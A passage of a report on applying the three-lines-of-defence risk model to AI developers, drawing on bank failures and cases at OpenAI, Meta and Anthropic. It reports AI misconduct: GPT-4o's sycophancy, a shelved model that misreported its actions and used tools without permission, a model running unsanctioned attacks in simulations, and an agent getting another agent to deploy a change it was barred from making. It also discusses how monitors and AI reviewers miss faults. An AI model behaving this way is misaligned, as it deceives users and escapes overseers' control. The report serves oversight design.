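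From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Managers slowly arranged some extra funding, and they switched to less conservative assumptions for the test. A strong second line should have objected to the switch, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year.

Internal audit was also among the weaknesses that supervisors wanted the bank to fix under a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action. They took more than seven months to draw it up, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The directors were no better placed to step in, because managers' reports did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November 2022. On 9 March customers withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the next day.

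Better lines of defence might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because so many of its customers were technology companies and investors who talked to one another and withdrew their money together. But after a limit was breached, managers at both Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse changed how they measured the risk, and nobody stopped them. Fernhill could guard against this by treating any change to a limit or test after a bad result as an override. The chief risk officer would then have to notify the board's risk committee, and the report would keep the old measure next to the new one.

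### Criticisms and alternative models

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the failures of British banks in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013). It concluded that the three lines had blurred responsibilities, diluted accountability and given banks a misplaced sense of security. It also found that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

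Arndorfer and Minto (2015), whose work Schuett summarises, identified four weaknesses in the model. First-line staff have incentives to put profit ahead of risk. Second-line staff are too close to the first line to be independent, and often lack the skill to challenge it. Internal audit depends on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors, which may be inadequate.

The first two weaknesses fit Credit Suisse well. The third, about skills, fits less well, because the analyst understood the danger but lacked the seniority to make anyone act on it. A company that focuses only on skills might hire better experts and still not give them enough authority. Skills do matter elsewhere, though. Soin and colleagues, writing in the risk managers' magazine Enterprise Risk (2020), found that the gap in knowledge between the first and second lines made it harder to keep risk work independent.

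Another common objection is that, as Davies and Zhivitskaya put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This happened at Credit Suisse, but mostly inside the first line, where traders relied on their risk team and each co-head denied responsibility for the business. The bank could have had the same problem without a second or third line. The committee on risky clients is better evidence for the objection, because it brought the first and second lines together and falsely reassured its members that somebody was dealing with Archegos.

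The model also costs money and slows decisions, as Zhivitskaya (2015) argues. It is hard to judge whether the expense is justified without knowing what the lines prevent. Spending too little on staff or systems can also lead to losses. At Credit Suisse, the trading business did not fund a systems change of about $150,000 that would have recalculated deposits as share prices rose. The change also needed Archegos's agreement, and the bank never found out whether Archegos would have given it.

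Critics have proposed adding lines to the model. Arndorfer and Minto's fourth line consists of supervisors and external auditors, who would work closely with internal audit. The Five Lines of Assurance, which Leech and Hanlon described in 2016, gives the board and senior executives their own lines. Including them has some appeal after two failures in which the people at the top knew too little. But Davies and Zhivitskaya report the argument that extra lines would overcomplicate the model, and say that neither firms nor regulators wanted a new structure.

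Silicon Valley Bank is a discouraging case for the fourth line. When the bank failed, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. In 2020 they had told it that "an independent and effective" framework of lines of defence was fundamental. Yet they rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 and did not lower a rating until August 2022. The Federal Reserve partly blames a supervisory culture that sought consensus and kept collecting evidence. The case does not fully test Arndorfer and Minto's proposal, because they wanted outsiders to cooperate more closely with internal auditors than happened here. But the supervisors already knew about many of the weaknesses, so closer cooperation would have helped only if it had made them act sooner.

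### Blaming the implementation

Defenders of the model usually reply that banks have implemented it badly. *Whose Line Is It Anyway*, a paper by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argues that the model's foundations are sound and that institutions which adopt it half-heartedly get "half-baked" results. In *The three lines of defence*, the trade publication Risk.net reports that supporters say the model can prevent serious misconduct, such as unauthorised trading, if banks implement it properly and heed its warnings.

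The Archegos case gives this reply some support. Archegos held similar positions at several other banks, and had told Credit Suisse that those banks required larger deposits and adjusted them as prices moved. The banks lost about $10 billion in total, of which the others lost roughly $4.5 billion, less than Credit Suisse lost alone. Most large banks say they use the three lines, which suggests that the difference lay in how they used them.

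But the reply can also excuse any failure. If people judge whether a bank implemented the model properly only after they know the outcome, they can conclude that every failed bank implemented it badly, and no result could count against the model. Risk.net's other article called *The three lines of defence* describes senior risk managers at a London conference who praised the model as "perfect" and "a great theoretical concept", and also called it "hugely flawed". People can easily hold both opinions if they credit the theory for successes and blame the bank for failures. The condition about listening to alarms is especially generous to the model, because making managers listen is a large part of the second and third lines' job.

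Researchers could make the defence testable by defining good implementation in advance. They might ask whether the second line has ever stopped a transaction, how quickly managers deal with breached limits, and whether auditors test fixes before closing issues. They would then score many banks on these points and track their losses. If the high-scoring banks later suffered as many serious losses as the others, the defence would be wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli did something close to this for risk functions, and their result supports the defence.

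Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of badly run banks suffer a disastrous loss within ten years, and implementing the model well halves that to 2.5%. Researchers would need about 900 banks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is one reason to study smaller, more frequent events, such as bad loans. However, a bank can manage its ordinary loans well and still be ruined by one client.

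Even if the defence is true, it has another problem. If most organisations that adopt the model implement it badly, a regulator who recommends it should expect mostly bad implementations. A developer like Fernhill should expect to implement it badly too, unless it has some reason to think it will do better than a large bank with decades of practice.

### Failures that never became public

Inquiries are a biased sample because governments and boards commission them after disasters, not when a bank avoids a loss by turning away a client. Bank staff who stop a dangerous trade also usually have good reasons to keep quiet, since disclosing it would embarrass the client and reveal how close the bank had come to a loss.

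Inquiries into disasters are good evidence of how the lines fail, but they can't show how often, because they don't count the disasters that risk staff prevented. Suppose the public knows of five disasters in which managers ignored the second line's warnings. If risk staff stopped 95 others in the same period, the lines worked 95% of the time. If they stopped only one, the lines failed in five cases out of six. Either way, the five inquiries would find much the same thing, that an analyst saw the problem and a committee did nothing.

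The fraud figures have a similar gap, because they include only detected frauds. We can't tell from them whether tips are the best way to detect fraud in general, or only the kinds of fraud that other people are likely to notice.

Private records of successful challenges would help but would be hard to interpret. If Credit Suisse's credit risk department had forced Archegos out in 2020, the bank would have lost a client worth $16 million a year, and the trading business might well have complained for years that the department had been too cautious.

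## What happened at AI companies

AI developers have a much shorter record than banks. In 2022 Schuett found no public evidence that any leading developer used the three lines model, and nobody appears to have compared developers that use it with those that don't. The evidence so far is what companies publish about their own roles and a few cases in which somebody did or did not stop a failure.

### Which roles developers report

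An outsider can look for three roles: an executive in charge of risk who does not also run research or product (the second line), an internal audit function that covers AI safety (the third line), and a board committee responsible for safety.

The earliest safety frameworks contained little about any of the three lines of defence. In the first three policies METR compared, developers stated only that they intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. In February 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed the frameworks published by then. Its paper, *Why frontier AI safety frameworks need to include risk governance*, argued that they should pay more attention to who is responsible for risks and who checks that person's work.

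Three leading developers' frameworks from 2025 give more detail. One is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Two online comparisons, *All the lab's AI safety plans* and *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, quote the governance rules of the other two.

| Developer | Risk executive | Internal audit of AI safety | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None named; a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations | None described | Safety and Security Committee |
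| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | None described | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | None named; internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | None described | No committee named |

Anthropic comes closest to having a named risk executive, but in October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. A chief science officer is well placed to understand the tests, but is also one of the people whose work the second line is supposed to challenge. OpenAI's advisory group has a similar weakness because its members come from across the company, and some may be reviewing releases that their own departments want.

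The empty audit column is harder to interpret, because a company marked "none described" may still have an audit role. All three companies signed the EU Code of Practice, whose standard terms call for someone such as a head of internal audit. They may have appointed that person without announcing it, or chosen another arrangement that they can justify to the AI Office.

A company that doesn't disclose having an internal auditor who covers AI safety may still have one, and this is more likely if companies with such auditors rarely disclose them. Suppose four of twelve developers have one. If three of the four disclose it, only one of the other nine companies has an auditor. If just one discloses it, three of the other eleven do.

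The documents also change. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI describes its practices across both documents, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone checking who is responsible for a risk at OpenAI therefore has to read both and find out which applies to the model in question.

Independent ratings are mostly unfavourable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked the independent oversight needed for such powerful systems. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its high standards are to be expected. The index uses evidence collected up to 8 November 2025.

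*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Risk governance was one of four parts of the assessment. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. The scores rate published commitments, so a company could do well with a detailed framework that nobody follows, and would do badly with a short one even if it had an excellent auditor.

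A customer can learn more by asking. The bank in Singapore that buys Fernhill's model could ask who heads internal audit, which committee that person reports to, and when the safety tests were last audited. None of this information would help an attacker. If Fernhill refused to answer, the bank could not conclude that the role was missing, but it would have no grounds for relying on it.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

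On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Developers train a model partly by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

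Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style |
| Release test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

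OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time, but nobody had created a test for it that updates had to pass. This resembles the gap at Fernhill, where two teams knew about flattery but neither was managing it.

The expert testers came closest to seeing the problem. They could report their unease, but they apparently could not stop the launch. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". It did not say who made the decision or whether anyone outside the research and product teams was involved.

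The user trial deserved less weight than it got. A trial of this kind measures whether people like a model, not whether the model flatters them, and people tend to like flattery. More users would not have helped, because they would only have made the measure of preference more precise. When people compare two versions, the margin of error on the share who prefer the new one falls from about three percentage points with 1,000 people to about 0.3 with 100,000.

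The testers' impressions could have led to a better measurement. Someone could have written 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, such as putting all their savings into a friend's bar, and counted how often each version approved. If the old version approved 10% of the plans and the new one 25%, a test of that size would have about a 98% chance of detecting the difference. Two or three people could probably write and run it within a few days.

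Users noticed almost immediately and posted examples online of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

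OpenAI responded quickly, without a regulator or a court forcing it to. But sycophancy is unusually easy for the public to spot, since anyone could reproduce it in a minute and post a screenshot. The same monitoring might have taken much longer to reveal bad advice about the blood thinner warfarin.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the user trial looked good. It also planned a test for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback, and clearer announcements of updates. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

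These are sensible changes, and the one about blocking launches addresses the mistake directly. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a tester's bad feeling was serious enough to stop a launch. If the product lead decides, testers will be in much the same position as before. At Fernhill, an expert tester's objection would go to the chief risk officer, who could take it to the board's risk committee.

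### Meta's chatbot standards, August 2025

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a Meta internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, among other things.

The problem was a written rule, so finding it didn't require a clever test. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. In the three lines model, the engineers were first line, and the lawyers and policy staff were probably second line. They could have objected, and presumably could have withheld their approval. It isn't public whether any of them did object, or whether Meta's internal auditors or its board's audit and risk committee ever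 saw the document.

Meta acted only after Reuters asked about the standards. It confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the updated document. Josh Hawley, a US senator, opened an inquiry the next day.

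If the passages were a mistake, several departments missed it. Reviewers from different departments usually read for different things. A lawyer may look for legal liability, a policy specialist for bad publicity, and an engineer for rules that contractors can apply consistently. Each may assume that somebody else has thought about children, so four people can sign a 200-page document without any of them reviewing the passages in question. This can make a miss much more likely than it would be if each reviewer judged the problem independently. Three independent reviewers who each had a 70% chance of objecting would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.3³).

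Reviewers may instead have read the passages and accepted them. That would be a worse problem than inattention, and more reviewers of the same kind would not have solved it. Parents or child protection specialists might have, because they would have had no reason to care how restrictive the rules made the product. When Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about Smart Check, they at least put their objection on record before the pilot.

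Fernhill could reduce both risks by having each reviewer sign for a named risk instead of for the whole document. A child protection specialist would sign the rules on conversations with children, and the chief risk officer would see at once if that signature was missing.

An internal auditor could also have caught the contradiction that Stone described between Meta's public policies and its working instructions. Reading only the policies would not have revealed it, but an auditor who checked 50 examples from the working instructions against the policies would have had a fair chance of finding a conflict, and a better chance by starting with the examples about children.

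### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), who broke the story in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that developers have rarely dropped a new model over safety concerns. The case is therefore a rare public example of a prevented failure.

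The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a user asks the model to tidy up a company's payroll records. If the model asks before deleting anything, the user can refuse, and if it reports truthfully afterwards, the user can restore what it deleted. If it does neither, the user may not discover the deletion until payday.

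Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) also reports. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI planned to focus on making later models safer and to build them on the same base model.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public but may not have made it, and the press coverage attributes it to OpenAI as a whole. The company's published procedures narrow the possibilities only a little. Under the Preparedness Framework, management decides after hearing from the advisory group, but in September 2024 OpenAI said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could also delay a release.

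OpenAI published the most recent description, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026, seven weeks after the decision. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the document's rules on governance. A model passes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

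"May check" leaves open whether the group checked this one. The rules may also have changed between September and November, since OpenAI was tightening its process throughout that period. OpenAI's earlier *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff began using it. OpenAI therefore already had at least one formal check that could stop a model, although it came before internal use rather than public release.

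Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement needs to know who made the decision. If Jain's department could block the release alone, OpenAI has given its safety staff real power. If the chief executive accepted their advice, the outcome depended on one person, who might decide differently when a competitor is ahead. If the board committee had to insist, management wanted to go ahead and an outside check worked. If everyone agreed from the start, nobody needed the power to overrule anyone else. A short decision record like the ones Fernhill keeps would show which of these happened without revealing anything dangerous.

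Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave good reasons to doubt that the decision was a publicity stunt, even though a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer event, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Making the decision despite these commercial risks is better evidence that safety results affect decisions than any framework is. But OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that week. AI agents had exceeded their permissions in a series of incidents over the summer, and Beaumont reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

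Jackson's main objection is that no private company should make this decision. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because competitors, or OpenAI itself next time, may be less careful. The three lines model does not answer this objection, because all three lines and the board belong to the company. But internal testing would remain necessary even if a government made the final decision, since its assessor would still need to learn about the bad test results from someone.

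The standard OpenAI applied is also open to question, because Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Jackson points out that on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported worrying results for the older model, which had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Still, if a new model only has to be no worse than the last one, it can pass with the same faults. Fernhill's 1% limit on badly handled conversations avoids this weakness because it does not depend on how the previous version performed.

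METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it had strengthened its safeguards since a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that it now monitored its models in most internal and external uses.

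### Where the structures held and where they failed

| Case | Who was in a position to see the problem | What they could do | Who acted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert testers, then users | Testers could raise concerns; users could complain in public | OpenAI, within days of the launch |
| Meta's standards | Legal, policy and engineering reviewers | Presumably refuse approval | Meta, after Reuters asked |
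| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers running internal tests | Report the results; any power to block is unknown | OpenAI, before the launch |

None of these cases tests a full three lines structure. Internal auditors do not appear in the public account of any of them, and nobody outside the companies knows what the directors were told or when. Each case is evidence about one or two connections between roles. At OpenAI in 2025, testers' concerns did not change the launch decision, but users' reactions led to a rollback. At Meta, reviewers saw the rule and approved it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the test results reached someone who was willing and able to cancel the release.

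A lack of expertise does not explain either failure very well, because OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong and Meta's reviewers needed no technical knowledge to understand a sentence about children. As at Credit Suisse, giving one named person the job of objecting and the power to make the company act on objections would probably have helped more than better experts.

OpenAI's two cases are the most useful to compare, because they involve the same company 17 months apart. In 2025 the concern was an impression and the measurements supported a launch, whereas in 2026 test results supported the concern. After GPT-4o, OpenAI had also promised to let deception block a launch, and deception was one of the two reasons it gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. That reform may have worked, but the faults in 2026 were also more alarming, and OpenAI was under far more pressure to show restraint.

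Three cases from two companies, like the inquiries into bank failures, cannot show how often such checks succeed. One case became public only because users could see the fault, another only because a reporter obtained a document, and the third only because the company cancelled a launch people were expecting.

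## Testing whether the lines work

A company has to test its own lines to learn how many faults they would miss, because other companies' failures can't tell it that. Fernhill now has owners, evaluators and an auditor checking for faults. Whether they catch almost all of them depends more on whether they miss the same ones than on how many checks there are.

### Why three checks may be little better than one

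If each line misses 20% of serious faults, and the lines miss faults independently, 8 in every 1,000 get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that 100 of those 1,000 faults are invisible to everyone at Fernhill, while each line still catches 800 overall:

1. All 800 catches must come from the 900 visible faults, so each line misses 100 of these, or one in nine.
2. If the lines miss visible faults independently, about one gets past all three (900 × 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1.2).
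3. Adding the 100 invisible faults gives about 101 in 1,000, or 10%.

More than twelve times as many faults get through, although each line performs exactly as well as before when tested separately. A fourth line of the same kind would catch only one more fault, whereas making half of the invisible faults visible would roughly halve the number that get through. The 10% is illustrative, but the example shows why Fernhill needs to know which faults all the lines miss, as well as how each line performs separately.

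### Where shared blindness comes from

One common reason the three lines miss the same problems is that they share test data. If the product team, the evaluators and the auditor all use the same 1,000 test conversations, and everyone in those conversations states their distress plainly, then all three will miss users who only hint at it. Running the test three times makes the result more precise, but it still covers only users who state their distress plainly.

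Pay can have the same effect even when people see the fault, if everyone's shares rise in value when the model launches.

Reports are a third source, because anything the product team leaves out of the release assessment will also be missing from the review memo and the auditor's files. The second and third lines therefore each need some information that has not passed through the first, such as the letters Fernhill's auditor takes from the legal department's post.

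AI is the newest reason that all three lines may miss the same fault. If one model helps to write the code, review it and audit the review, a fault that the model cannot detect may get past all three.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the Chinese news site 金融界's summary of a company filing. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, under human supervision, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), though people still decided whether to deploy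 a model.

AI also checks much of this work. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer" of the company's code. Several agents, each with a narrow task, review every proposed change, and people must approve changes to the most sensitive code.

In the third line, 93% of the 161 heads of internal audit polled by Gartner in May 2026 reported some use of AI (Gibson, 2026, *Audit functions use AI, but many lack a formal strategy*). Much of this use is probably light, since only 15% of teams had structured uses for it (Markovic, 2026, *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*). A company could easily end up using one model in all three lines without planning to, though these figures don't show that any developer already does.

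### Whether AI reviewers miss the same faults

The research gives good reason to doubt Clinton's claim that separate review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", especially if the agents run on the same model. Narrow tasks do make agents look for different things, and an agent that checks only access rights may notice a fault that a general reviewer overlooks.

Models from different companies tend to get the same items wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and the sample deliberately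 included items that had divided those people, so the errors are less clear-cut than, for example, a bad answer about warfarin.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A calculation based on the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. A company that compares its reviewers two at a time can therefore underestimate how often all of them will miss the same fault.

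The obvious remedy is to use a different company's model as the reviewer, but the benefit may be small. For two reviewers with miss rates *a* and *b*, and a correlation *r* between their misses, the share of faults that both miss is:

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If each misses 20%, the joint miss rate is 4% when *r* is 0 and 20% when *r* is 1. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of models that judge the same claims. In one set of tests, which read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced *r* from 0.36 to 0.26. With miss rates of 20%, that would lower the joint miss rate from about 10% to 8%. The measured gain was smaller. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method, the share was slightly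 higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A reviewer from another family can share fewer errors with the builder but make more errors of its own.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote them, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's leading model raised the share to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Fernhill should therefore give more weight to an AI reviewer's accuracy than to whether it differs from the model that wrote the work.

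Having the same model review its own work is still useful. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that when models were given their own code, which contained proven security flaws, and asked to look for flaws, they identified 70 of 89 cases. The figure leaves out false alarms, but it shows that a model can catch mistakes it has just made if someone tells it what to look for.

Subtler faults are harder to catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 software changes at three levels of effort. Of these changes, 55 had passed the usual tests but were wrong according to a stricter one. Opus 5.5, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted fewer than 45% at any setting. These figures may overstate the reviewers' errors, because the original request may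 not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked in 32 of the 55 cases.

AI reviewers are worth using at these rates, since people also miss faults and cannot read everything. But Fernhill should not count several AI reviews as several lines, and three precautions would make them more useful:

- **Give the reviewer a written requirement.** As *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out, a reviewer without one can only check the code against itself. For the people-search feature, the objections that Fernhill recorded during its consultation are a good start.
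- **Send disagreements to a person instead of taking a vote.** On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The majority had often outvoted a model that knew the answer.
- **Have people check a random sample of what every AI reviewer approved.** They should start from the requirement and not from the code, because tidy AI-written code "can lower the reviewer's guard", as one practitioner put it in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

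Agents in different roles may also work together when they are supposed to check each other. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate incidents but not deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the repair. A human reviewer caught this. Clinton's lesson is to restrict what agents can reach and do, including which other agents they can contact, rather than rely on their instructions.

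### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

*AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Fernhill can choose from four kinds of test.

**Reading documents** is the weakest test. It is a quick way to find missing roles, and it can show that the chief risk officer has a right to escalate an objection, but not that anyone would use that right.

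**Tracing past decisions** is better. An auditor follows five releases and five serious complaints from the earliest warning to the final decision, using messages and test records as well as the official file. This shows what people did under real pressure, but the auditor can trace only warnings that somebody gave. Fernhill can also replay old faults through its current checks. Anthropic did something similar, and Clinton reports that its automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, which is a useful improvement but would still have missed most of them.

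**Rehearsing an escalation** tests a route that people may never have used. At four o'clock on a Friday, the chief risk officer objects to a fictional release and asks the board's risk committee to meet. Fernhill then checks whether the committee can meet within three working days, whether the directors receive the full review memo, and whether engineers can stop the rollout. A rehearsal finds practical obstacles, such as an out-of-date phone number for a director. It provides little evidence of whether people would object to a real release when doing so could lose the company a customer.

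**Planting known faults** is the strongest of the four tests because it is the only one that measures how many faults the lines miss. A planted fault might be a failed test run left out of a release assessment, a test version of the assistant that gives the wrong advice about warfarin, or a politely worded report of serious harm among the day's 4,000 messages. Anthropic's security staff test new AI reviewers this way, by trying to slip malicious changes past them.

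### How to plant faults and read the result

The board's audit committee should ask an outside reviewer to plant the faults, because an internal auditor who planted them would know where to look. The reviewer keeps a sealed list of the faults, and one engineer outside the test has a copy and removes any that are still undetected before release. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. Spreading the faults over the year also prevents a week of unusual care from inflating the result.

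Suppose Fernhill's lines catch 20 out of 20 faults. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, because lines that missed 14% of such faults would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). To show at the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the lines would need to catch 59 out of 59 (0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%).

Even that result would apply only to faults like those planted. People can plant only the faults they can imagine, so the test tends to leave out those that everyone overlooks. If Fernhill asks its own AI model to invent the faults, it will mostly get faults that the model can recognise. Pharmacists, tenants' advisers and evaluators who have worked at other companies can suggest better ones, and public incident databases contain real ones. An AI reviewer may also recognise an artificial fault and check more carefully than usual, so the planted faults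 should resemble those found in ordinary work.

The same method can measure how much two lines' misses overlap. Suppose the first and second lines separately examine the same 40 planted faults and each misses eight. If their misses were unrelated, they would share one or two on average (40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6). If they share five, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 tests, the lines almost certainly have a common blind spot, and those five faults are a good place to start looking for it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes that researchers also plant known defects, because public records cannot show whether AI authors and AI reviewers fail together.

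### Five measures for the board

Between tests, directors need a few figures that they can follow from quarter to quarter. There is little guidance on which to choose. Even Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a long review of what remains unsolved in the field, leave out monitoring and review to keep their scope manageable. These five would suit Fernhill:

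| Measure | How managers could game it | How directors could misread it | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides and their outcomes | Persuade the chief risk officer to withdraw an objection before anyone records it | Zero may mean agreement or silence, and a good outcome may be luck | Objections in draft memos that are missing from the final ones |
| Time from first warning to decision | Date the warning from the first formal meeting | A quick decision may be a quick dismissal | The oldest message about the problem |
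| Share of serious faults first found by outsiders | Rate those faults as minor, or say that staff already knew | The share can rise because reporting became easier | A second rating by someone outside the product team |
| Audit findings overdue | Extend the deadline or close the finding early | Zero may mean that auditors raise only easy findings | Extended deadlines, and repairs that failed a retest |
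| Complaints that changed a system | Count trivial changes of wording | A low figure may mean weak complaints or deaf managers | A few serious complaints that the company rejected |

The third measure comes closer than any other routine figure to showing what all the lines miss. If outsiders were first to find 6 of last year's 50 serious faults, 12% got past whichever lines had looked by then. An internal audit might have caught some of those 6 later, but outsiders will have missed other faults too. Three independent lines that each caught 80% of faults would have let through fewer than one of the 50, so 12% should make directors suspect that the lines' failures have a common cause.

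Most of these numbers will be small, so directors should not give much weight to changes in them. If outsiders find four of ten serious faults one year and two of ten the next, the difference could easily be chance. Reading the cases themselves is more useful. Each of the five measures is easier to manipulate than to improve, so no manager's bonus should depend on any of them.

Measures of activity are even weaker evidence. Clinton reports that the share of code changes at Anthropic that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This could mean that reviewers now find more faults, that the code contains more of them, or that reviewers comment more freely. The last explanation is less likely because Anthropic requires its agents to prove that a finding is valid. But only a count of missed faults could show how good the reviews are.

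### What a staff survey can show

Fernhill has to ask its staff to find out whether zero overrides means agreement or silence. Measure 8.3 of the EU Code of Practice, in the copy published by Zacherl, commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples. In these, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. Staff also say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework. The Code sets no pass mark for any of these.

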